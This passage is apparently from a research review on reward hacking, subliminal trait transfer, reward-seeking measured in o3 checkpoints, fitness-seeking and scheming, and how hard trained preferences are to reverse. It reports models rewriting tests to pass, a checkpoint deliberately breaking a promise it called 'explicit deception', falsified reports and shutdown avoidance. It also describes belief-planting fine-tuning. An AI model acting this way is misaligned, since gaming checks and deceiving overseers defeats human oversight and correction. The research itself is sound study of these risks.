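Turner thinks the perfect-labels result supports the view in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. On this account, it matters why the model gave an honest answer as well as whether it gave one.

Some commenters thought this claimed too much novelty, because researchers had long discussed models that earn high reward for the wrong reasons. Others replied that this case is different because the habit the model picked up, thinking about the tests, did nothing to get its answers accepted, unlike a wrong goal that happens to earn reward.

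A more useful objection separates two claims:

- Training strengthens the line of reasoning written out in an accepted answer.
- Training strengthens the internal computation that produced the accepted answer.

The commenter who drew this distinction considered the first claim clearly true, since the written reasoning is part of the text being imitated. The second is less certain, because the gradient favours whatever change most easily makes the tokens more probable, which may involve a different computation from the one that originally produced them. The commenter still thought the second claim was probably true to a large extent.

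The details of the experiment support the objection. The model wrote its answers with the system prompt present, but training calculates the gradient of log π(y | t) with the prompt removed. Training never reruns the computation that produced the answers, so that computation can affect the update only through their text. The update would have been identical if a different network had written the same 146 answers.

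Turner's claim is more plausible for reinforcement learning with fresh samples and unchanged prompts. Training then computes the gradient on the same prompt and text, using the same weights that wrote the answer. The original computation is active again, so training can strengthen it directly. Even then, a simpler computation may replace it. In a small experiment that one forum user described, a model filed expense claims and got more reward for larger payments, but lost reward if its reasoning openly planned to lie. It learned to inflate the figures while its reasoning looked innocent. Deleting the reasoning didn't stop the inflation, so the written reasoning wasn't causing it.

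The simplest experiment that could help separate the two claims is to remove the reasoning and fine-tune the model on the honest programs alone. If hacking no longer rises, the written reasoning was responsible. If it still rises, the programs must contain some trace of the prompt that produced them. Azarbal agreed that this experiment would be informative, and most commenters expected the increase in hacking to disappear.

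Researchers could also keep the reasoning but select traces that don't mention the tests. One commenter saw an 80% chance that removing traces with a stated intention to pass the tests would at least halve the effect on other base models. Azarbal predicted that halving the mentions of tests would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in the other models.

These experiments test the effect of the text. To test the second claim directly, researchers would need two networks that write the same answers using different internal computations. One might rely on the listed tests and the other on the problem description, which activation patching could confirm. The researchers would then train both networks on identical accepted answers. The result would support Turner if each network came to rely more heavily on its original computation, and the objection if both shifted towards the same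 easy one.

### Traits carried by lists of numbers

Selected outputs can also carry a trait that no reader would notice. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported this effect and called it *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced and examined it in open models.

The experiment uses a teacher model with a system prompt stating that it loves cats. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter keeps only the outputs that consist entirely of correctly formatted numbers. The student, a copy of the same model without the cat prompt, is then fine-tuned on 10,000 of these lists. Afterwards, the student may name cats much more often when asked for its favourite animal. The cat prompt slightly changes which digits the teacher writes, and learning to match those digits apparently also changes what the student says about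 animals. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work in which the effect disappeared when training skipped the tokens where teacher and student would have made different predictions.

The effect depends heavily on the fine-tuning method. Cloud and colleagues trained their open models with LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix W₀ and adds a correction,

W = W₀ + (α/r)·B·A,

where B has only r columns, A has only r rows, and α sets the size of the correction. A low rank r leaves few numbers to train. For the model Qwen2.5-7B, Nief and colleagues found that the preference for cats passed to the student most strongly at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. A preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. Both very low and very high ranks weakened the effect, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. A restricted update may force the student to fit the digits by a route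 that also changes its preferences, while a larger update can fit the digits separately.

The student's prompt matters just as much. The table shows how often students trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves. The original model mentioned them 8.9% of the time.

| System prompt in training | LoRA rank | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT's prompt |
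|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 8 | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

In some students trained with Qwen's usual prompt, most of the effect came from how the LoRA correction processed the word "Qwen". Switching the correction off at that word alone removed nearly all of the effect. A preference that appears only after a particular phrase is much narrower than a general goal, even when it determines 98% of the answers.

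The title of Nief and colleagues' paper is stronger than its evidence. They could not test their explanation on the GPT models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Subliminal learning is one possible explanation for the extra hacking in the perfect-labels experiment. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner trained several base models partly to check for it, since a purely subliminal effect should not pass from one base model to another. The extra hacking appeared in all of them, so the visible reasoning probably caused much of it. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had generated the data, so subliminal learning may have added to it there.

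### When the filter lets hacks through

In practice, filters often accept some outputs that they should reject. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a task in which they could count these wrongly accepted outputs exactly. The model must combine a few given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It can edit both the problem file and the test file, so it can pass by solving the problem, changing the target to something easy, or rewriting the test so that it always succeeds.

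The researchers collected 16,000 attempts from OpenAI's o4-mini and, following common practice, kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Fewer than 200 of these, about 1.2%, were hacks. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it could not find a solution. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on the filtered data, then trained them further with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test.

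Without the fine-tuning stage, only two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning, models that had not learned to hack before began to do it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate rose from near zero to 96% during reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning affected some models much less. Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

When the researchers removed every hack from the fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and repeated the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero. The model also solved about 78% of the problems honestly, more than in any other condition they tried. This is strong evidence that the small number of hacks in the original data caused the later hacking, at least for this model. In a further test on three smaller models, the researchers kept the data set at 2,000 examples and varied the share of hacks.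 With 5% hacks, hacking generally appeared later than with 10% or 20%, and in two of the models it also levelled off at a lower rate.

Selection made hacking common after imitation had made it possible. As an illustration, if hacks always passed the test and honest attempts passed half the time, each round of pass-or-fail selection would double the odds of a hack. Hacks would grow from 1.2% of attempts to about 61% after seven rounds. A developer who measured hacking only after the imitation stage would have seen almost none.

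Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may also have learned a particular way to cheat from the examples. It nearly always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target. The two models differ in size as well as training, so this comparison can't show whether the examples caused the difference.

Removing successful hacks doesn't always stop a network from learning to hack. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, screened out every successful hack during reinforcement learning, but hacking still emerged in four of ten runs. This happened because the training data still contained correct solutions that also overwrote the tests, as well as failed hacks.

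### From one exploitable task to another

If networks learned only the particular tricks that passed a filter, learning to cheat on one task should have little effect on others. *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (Nishimura-Gasparian et al., 2024) was an early test of this. The researchers built eight sets of tasks whose scorers rewarded undesirable behaviour. They used expert iteration to train a language model on four of the sets, which included familiar faults such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The other four tested for different and more serious kinds of hacking. Training on some of the sets made the model hack more often on tasks it had not seen.

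*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) later found similar generalisation after fine-tuning models directly on harmless examples of hacking. The models then chose less knowledgeable graders and wrote themselves generous reward functions. GPT-4.1 also showed unrelated bad behaviour, such as trying to avoid being shut down. The examples were chosen to demonstrate hacking, so the result shows how far such a habit can spread, but not how often ordinary filtering would produce it.

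Countdown-Code comes closer to ordinary practice. Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. They showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. Another language model checked for solutions that copied answers from the visible tests or returned fixed values to pass them.

| Model | Hacking before training | After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
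|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |

Qwen3-8B's hack rate, measured as a share of the solutions that passed the visible tests, was 3% after fine-tuning and rose to 17% only after reinforcement learning. The models had learned from the training data to overwrite the test, but on HumanEval they copied expected answers into their programs. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the scorer. Penalising hacks during reinforcement learning reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hack rate on HumanEval from 38% to 15%, which supports a link between the two behaviours.

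This is broader than a memorised trick, but an aim to score highly and a general habit of taking shortcuts whenever tests are visible would explain it equally well. The test for reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues designed could help distinguish the two explanations.

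## Do trained language models come to aim at the grader's approval?

A model that aims at its grader's approval and one that aims at what its developers intended earn the same reward on tasks where the grader's preference matches the developers' intent. More training on such tasks therefore won't favour one model over the other. The two behave differently only when the grader's preference departs from that intent, or when a model predicts that it does.

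In one example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

### What counts as reward-seeking

A model is reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what its grader rewards guide its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues use "grader" broadly, for a reward model in training, an automatic marker in an evaluation or a monitor of the deployed model. A program can exploit its reward without being reward-seeking. A well-known program that played a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting targets for points and never finished the race, but nothing suggests that it represented a grader. Reward-seeking can also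 vary by task, so a model might think about graders when it writes code but not when it chats.

A model's written reasoning does not reliably show whether it is aiming at the grader's approval. On evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training) reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so they took some of those actions without stating any reasoning about the grader. Højmark and colleagues therefore change what a model believes about its grader and observe whether its behaviour changes.

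### Training in opposite beliefs

The researchers use *synthetic document fine-tuning* to change a model's belief. They have a language model write thousands of articles, memos and textbook pages that treat an invented fact as true, then fine-tune the model under study on these documents.

They make two copies of each model. For the first copy, the documents report that OpenAI's code grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Each copy trains on about 9,200 documents, half of them about each party. Both copies then do the same coding tasks, and the measure is

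rate of comprehensions in copy 1 − rate of comprehensions in copy 2.

If one copy used comprehensions 90% of the time and the other 40%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both the grader and the users would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the users would have a negative gap.

The documents describe two parties because describing only one might not show whose approval the model is seeking. In early trials, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU law that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it used them. In the same way, a model that cared only about users could infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. Setting the grader directly against another party blocks this inference.

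The documents also avoid describing how AI models behave. This matters because a model can apparently pick up a habit from a description of it, which would spoil a test of whether it acts on beliefs about its grader. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed reward hacking by Claude without demonstrating it. Documents that portrayed Claude as prone to hacking raised the hacking rate of one of the larger models from 4.7% to 9.1%, while documents that portrayed Claude as never hacking lowered it to 3.5%.

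Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would take much less work, but a model may not believe an odd claim it reads there, or may respond to what it thinks the tester wants. Højmark and colleagues tried this version too. The test worked on models explicitly instructed to favour one party, and it showed both early and late o3 checkpoints leaning towards the grader. However, the late checkpoint's gaps were no larger than the early one's, and many were smaller.

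The researchers conclude that the prompt version can detect reward-seeking but can't measure how much there is. They may be right, since the late checkpoint was also less responsive to instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps. But they rejected the prompt version partly because it didn't show the increase that they expected and that the document method found. So the disagreement between the two methods is also a reason to be somewhat cautious about the increase itself.

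### Checking the measure on models with known targets

To test the measure, the researchers needed models whose aims they already knew. They built three from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, training one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each one, they told the model to favour that party in tasks where the parties wanted different things, and kept only the attempts whose final action suited that party. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing the party appeared to be its own aim, and fine-tuned on the results.

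On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified the party each of the three models was devoted to. For example, the model devoted to the grader had an 81-point gap in the grader's favour when the documents set the grader against users. In three other coding evaluations, the measure was still correct for the models devoted to the grader and the leadership, but the model devoted to users had a result slightly in the grader's favour.

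Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of gpt-oss-120b, because the model leaned towards the grader before training. Training had moved it towards users in all four evaluations. The measure therefore seems better at comparing versions of a model than at showing whom one version favours. The gap measured in one version could also reflect documents that happen to make one party more convincing, whereas a comparison uses the same documents for both versions.

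### What happened during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run for o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers tested three coding style choices: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, the fictional EU law. Covering these styles and parties required 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, which the researchers tested on 14 coding evaluations.

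On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whichever party the documents set against the grader. The table gives the estimated probability that the gap was larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one. These probabilities don't measure how much the gap grew.

| Evaluation | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
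| Coding with a promise to keep or break | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Longer programming exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 evaluations | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The gaps for the pairs without the grader, which serve as a comparison, stayed fairly flat. They weren't all completely flat, since the probability of an increase was 0.980 for users against EU law, though only 0.623 for users against leadership. But these gaps changed much less than the ones involving the grader, so the checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to any party that the documents described.

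The researchers then tried a preference with more at stake. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other swapped the two preferences. In the test, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish a program. To get access, it must promise a supervisor never to use the tool. The table shows how often it made the promise and then broke it.

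| o3 checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Training the late checkpoint on documents that said the grader rewards finishing hardly changed how often it broke its promise. Documents that said the opposite made it mostly honest, even though they also reported that the leadership wanted the task finished, so its honesty depended on its belief about what the grader rewarded. In a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports, the gap in behaviour between the two beliefs was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

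Later checkpoints refer to the documents more often, which could by itself explain the growing gaps. In ten of the evaluations, among the 20% of answers with the longest reasoning, the early checkpoint mentioned the documents' claims about 1% of the time and the late one about 11%. The researchers repeated the coding-style analysis using only answers that recalled the claims correctly. The average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each pairing with the grader. But at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers qualified in any of those ten evaluations.

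When the model's reasoning mentioned the documents, it was almost entirely about the grader and hardly ever about the other party. So in many of the coding-style tests, the model may have followed the only preference it recalled, without knowingly choosing the grader over the user. This still counts as reward-seeking, because the behaviour depends on a belief about the grader, but it is less worrying than deliberate disobedience.

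The late checkpoint deliberately disobeyed at least once. In a transcript the researchers picked out from the promise test, it recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would mark failing tests as a fail, called its own plan "explicit deception" and broke the promise.

### Models trained to hack

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two more models for the experiment. It had trained them by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, rewarding them for passing the tests, and both had learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared them with the original models. The figures below are for comprehensions on short Python tasks, averaged over the three parties set against the grader.

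| Model | Gap before hacking training | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The gaps generally grew in the other evaluations and for the other matters of style too, except for Kimi K2.5 in the promise task. Redwood had independently formed the impression that Kimi K2.5 had absorbed the hacking training less deeply. The documents described OpenAI's grader, which may be less relevant to a model from another company.

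These results help answer a question Countdown-Code left open, whether models that hack aim for high scores or only have a habit of taking shortcuts. The documents never mention editing tests, and writing a comprehension instead of a loop is not a shortcut. A habit of cheating alone would not explain why a model changes its coding style when its beliefs about the grader change. At least for gpt-oss-120b, hacking training seems to have strengthened something more general than the specific hack.

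The evidence has other limits besides the variation between tasks. The o3 results come from one training run of one model family, and most of the tasks were short. Some models may recognise an evaluation as a test, which would change what it measures. The measure also doesn't distinguish between a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights. If a new model showed no gap, it might not be reward-seeking, or the documents might have failed to change its beliefs. In a discussion of the work, Højmark and colleagues add that training on false documents might stop working on more capable models, which could notice that the documents don't fit with what else they know.

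Safety training might reduce the effect, but the o3 run included none. A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that the unmodified gpt-oss-120b leaned towards the grader despite its safety training.

Newer models also show signs of grader awareness. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found such signs in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic weakened Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model earned less reward in training. However, Anthropic described the effects as mainly superficial, such as fewer habits of style and presentation that graders encourage. The model wasn't clearly pursuing the grader's approval at the user's expense.

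### Fitness-seeking

A model could do well in training by aiming at several things other than reward. Alex Mallen makes this argument in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), which develops one branch of the behavioural selection model. Mallen describes three idealised aims:

- **Reward on the episode.** The model wants a high total reward for the set of actions that are graded together.
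- **Return on the action.** Each action aims only at what will strengthen that action in training. This is its return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at the next two steps, and γ sets how much later rewards count.
- **Influence on deployment.** The model wants its current motivations to shape the version that developers eventually use, even if this means giving up reward now.

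If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, every action has the same return, and the first two aims lead to the same behaviour. Filtered fine-tuning is similar because it gives every token of an accepted answer the same weight, so imitating accepted answers would not favour either aim.

Fitness-seeking and scheming are both general enough to work in every training task, but Mallen gives a reason to expect fitness-seeking. Scheming requires an extra reasoning step, that the model should seek approval only while this serves some further goal. The model never needs the part about when to stop during training, so Mallen suggests that this part might disappear and leave a fitness-seeker. Mallen considers all this far from certain. A rote trick, such as hard-coding the answer to a faulty test, doesn't count as fitness-seeking.

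The contrastive results fit this hypothesis but can't show which aim a model has. Any of the three aims, or scheming, would give the model a reason to satisfy the grader and so could produce a gap in the grader's favour. A patchwork of very narrow drives fits the results less well, since earlier training is unlikely to have produced a drive to use single quotation marks for the grader's sake. A somewhat broader drive, such as meeting whatever marking criteria apply to code, would fit.

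The distinction matters because developers might respond to one kind of fitness-seeker in a way that produces another. The honest test described earlier should expose a model that seeks immediate reward, provided it believes the offer. If developers keep training until the model passes, they may end up with one that gives up reward to keep its influence. But Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* points out that a model whose only goal is a high grade would be easy to satisfy, because developers could give it the grade without changing the deployed weights.

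### Does this apply to distilled selection?

The o3 checkpoints and Redwood's models learned through reinforcement learning, not by imitating selected outputs. But the two methods can put similar pressure on what a network outputs in training, because filtered fine-tuning initially moves a network's weights in the same direction as reinforcement learning, and best-of-n is the exact solution to a reinforcement-learning problem.

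The equivalence covers a network's outputs in training, but whether the network seeks reward depends on how it would behave if its beliefs changed. Imagine two networks that both write comprehensions 90% of the time on every training prompt, one out of habit and the other because it believes that the grader rewards them. The KL divergence between their outputs on those prompts is zero, so no filter on those outputs could separate them. The researchers then train two copies of each network to hold opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. Both copies of the first network still write comprehensions 90% of the time, while the copies of the second might write them 90% and 10% of the time, a gap of 80 percentage points.

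No published study appears to apply the contrastive measure to a model trained only by expert iteration or rejection sampling. In a straightforward experiment, researchers could train two copies of a model against the same grader, one by reinforcement learning and one by repeated imitation of accepted answers, until both had the same acceptance rate. They could then compare the gaps.

The models that Højmark and colleagues built to check their measure partly answer this question, because they were trained with filtered imitation and no reinforcement learning. They show that imitation can produce a model whose behaviour follows its beliefs about the grader. But the rewritten reasoning in the training examples stated the aim outright, which an ordinary filter would not produce. The researchers suspect that this training instilled surface patterns more than deep preferences.

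*Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* reports an older experiment that is the closest one with ordinary selection. The researchers used expert iteration, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo for 15 rounds, each time on the best of five answers to each of 400 prompts. The model then hacked 2.6 times as often as before, on average, on four unseen sets of tasks, although the increase ranged from 1 to 19 percentage points.

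The model also reasoned more often about how someone would evaluate its answer. The scorer never saw this reasoning, but the winning answers that the model learned to imitate included it. Distillation can therefore pass on thoughts about the grader as part of the text, if those thoughts tend to accompany high scores. The experiment doesn't show whether the model would change its behaviour if it came to believe that the grader wanted something else.

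How the candidate answers are produced may also matter. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) reports that expert iteration may teach GPT-4o-mini to exploit its scorer more readily if the model first improves its answers by repeatedly reflecting on them in the prompt. The habits it learned very rarely carried over to other tasks.

Training models to imitate reward hacks has given mixed evidence about whether they come to aim at a high score. Models trained on School of Reward Hacks behaved like reward-seekers when they chose graders and wrote reward functions. But in each training example, the user described how the answer would be judged, and the answer did whatever the description mentioned. A model could learn from this either to do what scores well or simply to do what the criteria mention, as one of the researchers agreed in the discussion of *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment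 in LLMs* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues).

The two lessons have opposite effects when the criteria penalise a behaviour. A model that has learned to seek a high score should avoid the behaviour, while one that has learned to do what the criteria mention may do it anyway. The results varied with the wording, but on some questions the trained models were worse than the original at avoiding behaviour they recognised as lowering their reward.

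## Is a preference in the weights harder to change than one in the decoder?

A developer may discover after training that the scorer gave high scores to the wrong answers. The developer can replace a scorer in the decoder before the next answer. But if the network has learned to produce the high-scoring answers without the scorer, the developer has to change the network, and earlier selection may have made the wanted answers very rare.

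### Who can change what

| Task | Preference in the decoder | Preference in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Read the criterion | Read the answer key or tests, or try out the reward model on sample answers | Compare outputs with those of the original network |
| Change it | Replace the scorer | Train the network again |
| Limit its strength | Draw fewer candidates or give the score less weight | Stop training early, or average the weights with an older copy |
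| Switch it off | Return the first draw | Load the original weights, if anyone kept them |
| Pay for it | About n draws for every answer | One training run, then one draw per answer |

These tasks require different kinds of access. Dai and Du point out that someone who receives only text from a model can draw several answers and use a new scorer to choose among them. Someone who also sees the token probabilities can adjust them, but only someone with the weights can fine-tune the network. A customer can therefore add a preference to a model whose weights a company keeps secret, but can't remove one from those weights.

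Scorers in a decoder are also easy to combine. A developer can add the scores from a correctness check and a style check, then drop the style check later. A network distilled from the combined score has only one set of probabilities, which reflects both checks. Dai and Du similarly argue that adding a new goal to a planner takes only one extra term, while a policy is trained for a single reward.

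Easy editing is a drawback when the scorer is a safeguard, because anyone who runs the network without the scorer gets the dangerous answers it would have screened out. A preference in the weights is copied along with them, although later fine-tuning may remove it.

### Replacing the scorer after distillation

Suppose a developer has run two exact rounds of best-of-4 distillation on the A/B/C network, using the scorer that ranks C highest. The network now gives C 81% of the time and A 0.03% of the time. The developer then switches to a scorer that ranks A highest.

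If the network gives A with probability a, the new decoder returns A with probability 1 − (1 − a)^n. The table shows how the result depends on the number of earlier rounds.

| Rounds under the old scorer | Probability of A in one draw | Best-of-4 with the new scorer returns A | Draws needed to return A 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 97.4% | 1 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 42.6% | 7 |
| 2 | 0.00028 | 0.1% | about 3,250 |
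| 3 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | almost never | about 145 trillion |

After two rounds, the developer needs about 3,250 draws to get A as often as the original network gave it in one, because the old selection has almost eliminated A. A lookup table with the same probabilities would require just as many draws, so the system's continuing to answer C doesn't show that the network is resisting the change.

The same shortage affects training on the new scorer's winners. If the developer collects 1,000 best-of-4 winners from the twice-distilled network, there is a 32% chance that none of them is A.

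Sampling more randomly helps in this example. Sampling at temperature 2, which means raising each probability to the power ½ and rescaling, raises A's probability to 1.2% and cuts the required draws to 74. This works because the network has only three possible answers, all of them sensible. In real text, a higher temperature also makes nonsense more likely.

The simplest remedy is to go back to the original network. The developer can use it directly with the new scorer or fine-tune the distilled network on the original's answers. Someone who has only the distilled weights can do neither.

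### What a chess network could relearn

Miłosz and colleagues tried to change what Leela's Chessformer network had learned from a search. The network had learned to imitate the search, which isn't ideal preparation for playing without one. They trained it for 2,000 steps on its own games, played without search, using a policy-gradient method that rewarded moves leading to better positions.

Such training tends to concentrate on the moves that already look best, so they compared several ways of keeping other moves alive. One was an entropy bonus, which pushes the network to spread its probability over all legal moves. The others penalised either the forward or the reverse KL divergence from the original network. As in best-of-n distillation, the forward penalty strongly discourages dropping a move that the original network favoured, while the reverse penalty allows it.

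For example, suppose the original network gives two moves a probability of 0.5 each. If the new network lowers one move's probability to 0.01, the forward KL is 1.61 nats and the reverse KL is 0.64. If it lowers that probability to 0.0001, the forward KL rises to 3.91, but the reverse KL is still only 0.69, which is close to its maximum.

The table shows the geometric mean of the probability that the network would play a whole forced checkmate correctly if it sampled each move from its policy. It also shows the share of 100,000 puzzles the network solved by playing its top move, and its change in playing strength.

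| Training | Mate in 1 | Mate in 3 | Mate in 5 | Puzzles solved | Elo change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.915 | 0.615 | 0.161 | 93.9% | – |
| No penalty or bonus | 0.993 | 0.492 | 0.011 | 94.1% | +10 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.399 | 0.102 | 0.011 | 94.9% | −6 |
| Reverse KL | 0.978 | 0.721 | 0.126 | 94.8% | +16 |
| Forward KL | 0.954 | 0.712 | 0.169 | 94.9% | +12 |

Each Elo change has a margin of about 8 points, so the two KL penalties are tied on strength, but only the forward KL kept the probability of a mate in 5 above its original level. Without any penalty, that probability fell to 0.07 times the original. Puzzle accuracy alone would not have shown this loss, because the network solved slightly more puzzles with its top move. For a typical mate in 5, a decoder would need 6 draws from the original network to have a 60% chance of finding the whole line, and 83 from the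 one trained without a penalty.

The unpenalised network's openings narrowed even more. It put 99.9% of its probability on a single sequence of two moves by each side. In the original network, it took about 22,000 sequences to cover 95% of the probability.

Miłosz and colleagues then checked how often fine-tuning with either KL penalty corrected the original network's top move in 6,840 positions where that move was wrong.

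| Original probability of the right move | Positions | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 390 | 0% |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 1,345 | about 4% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| Above 0.30 | 2,208 | about 41% |

The researchers had conjectured that training on game results would restore winning moves that a preference for safe play had pushed out of first place. It did so mainly for moves that had only narrowly lost first place. They attribute this to sampling, since training can't reward a move the network never tries.

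That explanation is probably incomplete. A move with a probability of 0.04 is not very rare, but its probability must rise a lot before it becomes the top choice, and 2,000 small steps may not be enough. In more than 200,000 positions where the original network's top move led by over 60 percentage points, fine-tuning also turned no right answers into wrong ones.

### Supplying the missing answers

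The network can be trained on the missing answers instead of having to find them itself. In a control experiment, Miłosz and colleagues fine-tuned the same chess network directly on puzzle solutions. This quickly raised its score on the test puzzles to 96.8%, far higher than any of the self-play runs did, but damaged its play elsewhere. Its rating fell by 258 Elo points, and it lost 730 of 1,000 games to the original network.

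The gradients help explain why supplied answers work faster. Fine-tuning on a supplied copy of A moves the weights in the direction ∇log π(A). If the network instead has to sample A to earn a reward of 1, the average update is only π(A) times as large. When π(A) is 0.00028, the update from a supplied example is about 3,500 times as large as the average update from sampling.

This may be why researchers often find trained preferences fragile, even though such preferences are hard to reverse by selection alone. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *elasticity* for the tendency of fine-tuned models to drift back towards their pre-training behaviour when fine-tuned further. The more alignment training a model had received, the faster it reverted when trained in the opposite direction.

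Ji and colleagues explain this by treating a model as a compressor of all its training data. Under their assumptions, training on new data worsens the model's fit to each earlier data set in inverse proportion to that data set's size. Pre-training uses far more text than fine-tuning, so the model loses its fine-tuned behaviour first.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, argue that narrow preferences are especially easy to reverse this way. In the simplest version of their model, training on a new answer lowers the score of every other answer in proportion to its current probability. Suppose a network gives approved answers 90% of the time and a single disapproved answer 10% of the time, and someone trains it on the disapproved one. If one approved answer holds the whole 90% (a narrow preference), its score falls ten times as much as each score would if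 ten approved answers held 9% each (a broad one). The first training step then lowers the total probability of approved answers 1.8 times as fast in the narrow case as in the broad one.

Their experiments on safety training were consistent with this prediction. They also found that after further training had weakened a model's safe behaviour, the model relearned it faster than it had learned it the first time. The same happened with sentiment and with misaligned behaviour. A developer who removes an unwanted preference and sees normal outputs may therefore still have a network that would relearn it unusually quickly.

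Both papers study alignment training in general, so their results may not carry over fully to networks distilled from search or best-of-n. Even if they do, the developer needs a source of good answers. When nobody has good answers and the original network is gone, it matters how much variety the distilled network has kept.

### How much variety training removes

Researchers often measure the usefulness of repeated sampling with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. Pass@k can fall while accuracy on a single draw (pass@1) rises. Suppose a network solves each of two problems 40% of the time. Its pass@1 is 40% and its pass@4 is 87%. If training changes the success rates to 90% on one problem and 10% on the other, average pass@1 rises to 50% but average pass@4 falls to 67%.

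Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) saw this pattern in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* when they fine-tuned small models on mathematics solutions. Pass@1 kept improving, but pass@k for larger k peaked early and then declined, as the models converged on a single line of reasoning for each question. Averaging the final weights with those of an early checkpoint recovered almost all of the lost pass@k and also improved pass@1. Developers who have kept an early checkpoint therefore have a rough way to limit how strong a preference in the weights is.

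Dang and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting with several equally good answers, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty cannot restore lost variety, because the good answers keep the relative odds they had at the start of training. Without the penalty, training eventually settles on one of them.

In larger models, the training data seem to matter a great deal. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked several versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published the data and intermediate checkpoints. Fine-tuning on about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teacher models removed an average of 62% of the variety in meaning among the base model's answers across 15 tasks. Some of this loss was useful because it came from removing wrong answers.

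Making the model answer without writing out its reasoning did not restore the variety, so Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss is in the weights. Further training on about 2.2 million examples from a broader range of sources recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. A developer can therefore partly undo this kind of narrowing, but it takes a lot of further training.

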